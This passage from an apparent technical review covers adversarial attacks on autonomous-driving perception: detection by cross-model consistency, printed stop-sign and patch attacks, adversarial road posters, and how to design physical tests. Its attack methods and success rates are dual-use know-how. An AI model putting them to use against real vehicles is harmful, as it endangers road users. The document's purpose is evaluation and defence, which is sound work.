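| Point | DAVIS | 69.7% | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Box | YouTube-VOS | 88.3% | 39.6% | 4.2% |
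| Box | DAVIS | 88.1% | 41.1% | 4.0% |

Boxes are the hardest prompts to attack, even though one term of the attack gives them five times the weight of other prompts. A box shows the object's position and size, so the model has less to infer from the image. The result for text can't be compared directly with the rest, because these experiments tested text prompts only on the dataset used to create the perturbation.

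The prompt also affects what counts as a low score. If an object fills half of its box prompt, a model that ignored the image and returned the whole box would get an IoU of 50%. SAM3 scores far lower than that on single images, at 4%. Its 40% on video is also below 50%, so it doesn't show that the model still recognizes much of the object. Testers should report each kind of prompt separately and include the filled box as a baseline.

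### Using disagreement to detect an attack

An attack that fails to transfer can help a defender. If a perturbation fools a car's detector but not its segmentation model, their outputs will contradict each other, and the car can flag the image as suspicious.

In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Kumar and colleagues (2022) detect attacks by comparing edges. Their network has one backbone and separate heads for segmentation and depth. The outline of a pedestrian should appear as an edge in the photograph, the segmentation map and the depth map. The check measures how similar the edges are between each pair of these, and reports an attack if the similarity is below the threshold for at least two of the three pairs. The thresholds come from clean images alone, so the defender doesn't need examples of attacks. Training also includes a loss that makes the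 edges agree more closely on clean images.

With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5% of clean images, the check detected up to 100% of attacked images, depending on perturbation strength. For a camera that takes 30 pictures per second, a 5% rate means 1.5 false alarms per second on average. A car couldn't brake at each one, so it would need to wait for several alarms in a row before braking.

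Chen and colleagues compare the boxes from an object detector with the masks from an instance segmentation model. A box and a mask match if they have the same class and overlap with an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. The consistency score, which they define as a harmonic mean, simplifies to

$$C=\frac{2M}{D+S}$$

where M is the number of matches, D the number of objects from the detector and S the number from the segmentation model. In the street photograph with six objects, the score is 1 if both models find all six. If an attack makes the detector report 20 boxes, only two of which match a mask, the score is 4/26, or 0.15.

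Chen and colleagues tested all 30 pairs of their detectors and segmentation models. The AUC for telling clean images from attacked ones was above 85% for every pair and above 95% for most, and the highest was 99.9%. An AUC covers all thresholds, so it can't be compared directly with a detection rate at 5% false alarms. For one pair, they note that a threshold of 0.75 would flag clean images, while 0.2 would miss attacks.

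The check also works when the perturbation transfers. Models with similar backbones both failed under attack, but in different ways. The attack on Faster R-CNN caused many more false detections of riders and motorcycles in that model than in Mask R-CNN. For some pairs, the consistency score fell as low as 0. The check can therefore work even when both models are wrong, provided they make different mistakes.

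An attack that changes little of the output is harder to catch. Chen and colleagues argue that the edge check may miss local changes, but their score has a similar weakness. If an attack hides one of the six objects from the detector alone, five matches remain and the score is 10/11, or 0.91, which would pass at either of the thresholds above. If the same pedestrian disappears from both outputs, the score is 1. Checking each object separately would catch the first case but not the second.

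The results above for the consistency score come from perturbations that each target a single model. Klingner and colleagues did consider an attacker who targets both tasks and knows about the check. This attacker raises

$$L=L_{\text{depth}}+L_{\text{segmentation}}-\mu L_{\text{edges}}$$

where L_edges is large when the edges disagree and μ sets its weight. They argue that this goal is hard to reach, since a step that makes the image fit the current outputs also changes the outputs. But the attack is untargeted and only asks for large errors in both tasks. It doesn't represent someone who wants to remove one pedestrian from the segmentation and depth maps and leave everything else alone. Such an attacker could aim both outputs at the same false scene, an empty road, so that they agree with each other, and the mismatch with the photograph would be limited to a small area. A convincing test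 of either check would include this attack and report how often the alarm goes off at a fixed rate of false alarms.

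## Testing against printed patches and altered objects

An attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the network to perturb every pixel of an image. An attacker without that access can still stick a printed patch on a sign or a jacket. The patch covers only part of the image, so the damage depends on which of the network's outputs it can influence.

### What a patch can reach

The receptive field of an output is the part of the image that can influence it. In a convolutional network, each layer computes each of its values from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 by 3 values, so receptive fields grow with depth. Ten such layers give a field 21 pixels wide. If the network also drops every second row and column of values after each pair of layers, the field is 125 pixels wide. A patch outside an output's receptive field can't affect that output. In a transformer with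 full self-attention, every output can depend on the whole image.

A classifier combines features from the whole image into one answer, so a patch in a corner competes with the rest of the picture. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) lists results for earlier patches, including one from 2017 that made classifiers name the attacker's chosen object in 98% to 99% of digital tests and in 93% of tests with a printed patch seen from one metre.

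A detector scores many regions separately. A patch on a pedestrian's chest lies inside nearly every candidate box for that pedestrian, but it may not affect the detection of a car across the street. Receptive fields usually extend beyond the boxes, though, so a patch can also affect boxes that don't contain it. DPatch, also on MohajerAnsari and colleagues' list, reduced a detector's mAP from 65.7% to zero with a 40-by-40-pixel patch, though only in digital tests.

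In segmentation, a patch on a wall can easily corrupt the predicted labels on and around it. It can make the network miss a pedestrian 300 pixels away only if it lies within the receptive fields of the pedestrian's pixels and the network relies on context that far away.

### The stop-sign dispute

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered road signs were little threat to a moving car. They perturbed 100 photographs of stop signs to fool the YOLO detector, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. For FGSM they used a budget of 51, far above the usual 8. The table shows how often YOLO detected the signs.

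| Printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative FGSM | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS (an older optimization attack) | 34% | 33% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the perturbation, but at 1.5 metres YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered prints, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. At half a metre, the iterative attack more than halved the detection rate. An attack can also work better from further away. In a test on only 30 signs, FGSM perturbations computed on a traffic-sign classifier lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, probably because their coarser patterns remained visible at the longer distance.

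The researchers also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera recording two frames per second. YOLO rarely misidentified the altered signs. In one run, it classified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack was not ideal, because it pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including the box coordinates, instead of concentrating on the stop-sign score.

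Soon afterwards, Evtimov and colleagues produced altered stop signs that did fool classifiers from many distances and angles. Some were posters that looked like faded signs, and others were real signs with stickers. In their tests, they cropped each image to the sign and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Evtimov and colleagues' own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates, on the grounds that the effect is too strong to need a significance test. It offers several reasons why a cropped classifier is a poor stand-in for a detector:

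- A tight crop removes most of the variation in size and position that a detector has to handle.
- In a 32 by 32 image, an attacker has few pixels to change. Each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64.
- A detector's boxes are never exactly right, so the pattern appears at a slightly different place in each box.
- A detector also uses the surroundings of the sign, which the crop removes.

The signs had been designed to fool classifiers, so the experiment tested whether the attack transferred to detectors. It couldn't show whether signs designed to fool detectors would work, and Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced such a sign.

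Three of the four researchers produced such an example themselves two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They used videos of approaches to stop signs to compute patterns that would hide the signs from Faster R-CNN. A tiny change was enough to hide a sign in a single image, but a pattern that worked across a whole approach had to be conspicuous. They printed three patterns and filmed them from a passing car. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the most extreme pattern in 37% of frames and an ordinary sign nearby in 74%. It detected the sign with one of the milder patterns in 65%, more often than the ordinary sign beside it (58%).

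That comparison was uneven because the altered signs were 30 inches wide and the ordinary ones only 20. The ordinary signs were therefore harder to detect, so the patterns' real effect may have been larger. Changes confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed. Lu and colleagues suggested that having to predict a box gives detectors some natural protection.

Two replies in 2018 used attacks designed for detectors. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with full access to its weights. They used expectation over transformation, which averages the loss over random sizes, angles, positions and backgrounds, so a change that helps in only one view counts for little. They also averaged the loss over all the region proposals, not just the best one. They altered only the red part of the stop sign and left the word "STOP" readable. Indoors, at distances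 of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees, their more conspicuous version made the detector report a person in 87% of the photographs. They also filmed the signs from a moving car.

The other reply came from Evtimov's own group. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explain that a sign moves through different cells of YOLO v2's grid as the car approaches, so a pattern has to work in all of them. The grid has 361 cells with five boxes each, or 1,805 candidates. The attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among these, since a simpler attack can fail if even one box still detects the sign. The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector failed to recognize the sign. The researchers computed the patterns on YOLO v2 and tested them on Faster R-CNN without recomputing them.

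| Alteration | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The poster's indoor results are almost identical on the two detectors, but outdoors the attack is much weaker on the detector it was transferred to. Later that year, *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) described further tests on a purchased stop sign against Faster R-CNN and the newer YOLOv3. Some attacks hid the sign, and others made the detectors report objects that weren't there.

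The exchange showed that printed alterations can fool a detector over a range of distances and angles. Lu and colleagues were right that signs built to fool a classifier didn't fool detectors, but the signs failed because of how the attack was designed, not because detectors had any lasting protection. Neither side tested a complete driving system, and Eykholt and colleagues listed attacks on real autonomous vehicles and segmentation networks as open questions.

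### From single frames to a whole approach

A car sees a sign in many frames before it has to act. In their first report, Lu and colleagues proposed that the car take a majority vote over recent frames. This helps against a weak attack but makes a strong one more effective. Suppose the car votes over nine frames and the attack's success in each frame is independent of the others. If the attack fools the detector in 40.2% of frames, as the poster did with Faster R-CNN outdoors, the vote is wrong 27% of the time. At 72.5%, the poster's outdoor rate on YOLO v2, the vote is wrong 93% of the time.

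If the system remembers a sign after detecting it once, an attacker trying to hide the sign has to succeed in all nine frames, which happens only 5.5% of the time even at a per-frame success rate of 72.5%. Memory helps an attacker who makes the system detect a sign that isn't there, since one success may be enough. These figures only illustrate the direction of the effect, because successive frames show the sign from nearly the same place and so aren't independent.

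In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks against commercial traffic-sign systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of one system, but overall success was much lower than the original papers suggested. The researchers think spatial memory is a likely reason, because many systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed its location.

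Tracking isn't a complete defence either. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports experiments in which it made attacks on a car's perception harder, but carefully designed ones still worked.

### Patches on people and vehicles in digital tests

Most current figures come from digital tests, in which software pastes the patch into existing photographs. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) include the controls that many studies leave out. They placed a patch at the centre of each object in the COCO dataset and measured mAP over all classes. They trained their patch, AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, but not on SSD.

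| Patch on each object | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.1% | 56.2% | 52.5% |
| Plain grey | 58.9% | 56.9% | 47.0% |
| Plain white | 53.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| AdvPatch (earlier attack) | 25.2% | 37.5% | 33.6% |
| AdvAD | 23.6% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

A plain white patch lowers the YOLOv5 score by five points more than a plain grey one. AdvAD lowers scores further than the white patch does, by 30 points on YOLOv5, 20 on SSD and 16 on Faster R-CNN. It does more damage to SSD, which it wasn't trained on, than to Faster R-CNN, which it was. On YOLOv5, AdvAD does only slightly more damage than AdvPatch, and on PASCAL VOC, AdvPatch does slightly more damage to that detector.

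*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a patch that targets only the detection of people. The patch lowers the scores of person boxes, moves the boxes off the person and interferes with duplicate removal. On the INRIA pedestrian dataset, it reduced mAP to 7.0% for YOLOv9 and 28.4% for Faster R-CNN, compared with 15.8% and 39.4% under AdvPatch. These scores treat the detections on the unpatched image as correct, so the clean score is 100% by definition. The paper describes a black-box attacker, but each of these patches was trained on the detector it attacked. The comparison also has no plain patch, so it is unknown how much of the loss comes from covering part of the body.

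In the attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, the attacker sees only the detector's scores. The attack makes a new patch for each image, chooses where to put it and enlarges it only when progress stalls. It succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5 and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer. The reported 89.7% for Faster R-CNN is doubtful. An attack counted as successful only if it lowered the object's score by at least 0.25, but the paper reports a typical fall of 0.075 for that detector. If nearly 90% of images had met that threshold, the typical fall should be much larger.

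Patches can also cause false detections. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, designed posters that resemble the road surface and make 3D detectors, which use a car's cameras to estimate where objects are around it, detect a vehicle where there is none. Each poster measured 2 by 4 metres and lay 7 to 10 metres from the car. An attempt counted as a success if the detector placed an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

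| Detector (ResNet-50 backbone) | No poster | Random poster | Photo of a real vehicle | Adversarial poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet4D | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVFormer | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |

The photograph is the most informative control. On BEVDet4D, a flat picture of a vehicle was nearly as effective as the optimized poster, so most of the poster's effect came from the detector classifying a picture as a real object. The poster's main advantage over the photograph on this model is that drivers are less likely to notice it. On BEVFormer, the photograph had little effect, so the poster's effect came mainly from its optimized pattern.

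### The same attacks in print

The evidence for printed patches is much thinner. Zhu and colleagues claim high success rates in real scenes but show only example pictures of vehicles and people. Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear a 24 cm patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. They report that the patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the person faced the camera. Those distances might suit an office entrance, but we can infer little from them about a street camera or a car. They compared the patched volunteers with people wearing no patch.

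MohajerAnsari and colleagues photographed a patch on bottles from about half a metre away, under four conditions. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle, for which the patch was made, a chair in one photograph and a television in another. It still labelled two new bottles correctly, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the bounding box in the wrong place. A test of whether the patch hides the object's identity would count two successes out of four, both on the original bottle.

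Wang and colleagues give the most detailed physical results. They printed a poster on banner fabric and trained a detector for their own camera.

| Condition | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 49.4% | 344 |
| Partly covered poster | 43.8% | 210 |
| Wrinkled poster | 40.2% | 256 |
| Shade | 28.3% | 276 |
| Indoors | 19.5% | 292 |

Lighting made more difference than wrinkles or partial covering. The table doesn't include the random poster or the vehicle photograph from the digital tests, so it doesn't show how much of the physical effect comes from the optimized pattern.

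### Patches against segmentation

In 2022, Nesti and colleagues tested adversarial patches on segmentation networks for driving, first with Cityscapes photographs, then in a driving simulator, and finally with a printed billboard outdoors. The patches damaged the networks' output in digital tests but were notably less effective in the real world, and the researchers questioned how much such attacks matter for driving.

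These results don't prove that segmentation is safer than detection. Most detector tests put the patch on the object it is meant to hide, whereas a billboard used against a segmentation model stands beside the road and has to affect pixels elsewhere. A fair comparison would put the same patch on the same pedestrian for both models, then move it away in steps.

In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann showed that perturbing one region of an image can change the labels some segmentation networks assign to another, untouched region. Networks that used more context were more sensitive to these attacks. The context that helps a network correct local errors also lets a patch affect distant pixels. The perturbations were digital, so the results don't show that a printed patch can change distant labels in a real street scene.

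The score has to separate errors on the patch from errors elsewhere in the image. A patch of 200 by 200 pixels covers 1.9% of a Cityscapes image. If the network mislabels only the patch, pixel accuracy falls by at most 1.9 points and no road user has disappeared. The tester should leave the patch's own pixels out of the score and report the other errors by distance from its edge. Errors within a few pixels of the edge matter little, but a pedestrian missed 300 pixels away means the patch is acting through the context the network uses to label other parts of the image.

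### What a physical test has to vary

Distance determines how many pixels the pattern covers in the image. For a camera with a focal length of f pixels, an object of width W at distance d appears about fW/d pixels wide. With f = 1,000, a 24 cm patch spans 160 pixels at 1.5 metres but only 16 at 15 metres, where fine detail is lost. The test should cover the distances at which the system has to make a decision, including those at which it starts to miss the clean object.

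A flat patch looks narrower when viewed at an **angle**, and at 60 degrees from head-on it appears half as wide. A pattern on clothing also folds with the fabric, so the wearer should walk and turn during the test.

Tests should cover sun, shade and artificial light, since Wang and colleagues' success rate varied by a factor of 2.5 across their conditions. Testers should report results for each condition separately, because an average over mostly sunny recordings would hide the difference.

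Printing changes a pattern's colours, and the change varies between printers. Chen and colleagues produced their stronger and weaker patterns on different printers to save time, so any comparison of the two also compares the printers. A test should use several copies on the same material, and more than one printer if an attacker could choose the printer.

Testers also need enough independent trials to estimate the success rate precisely. If an attack succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Hundreds of frames from one approach don't count as independent trials, because they share the same light, route and print. The tester should repeat the whole approach and count each run as one trial, with any tracking or memory switched on as in normal use.

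Every condition also needs a control with a plain patch of the same size, material and position, because an unpatched object shows only the detector's ordinary errors. If a detector misses a person in 10% of approaches without a patch, 35% with a plain patch and 80% with the adversarial patch, the adversarial pattern accounts for 45 points of the increase, and covering the person's jacket with paper accounts for the other 25. For attacks that make a detector report an object that isn't there, the control should be an ordinary photograph of that object.
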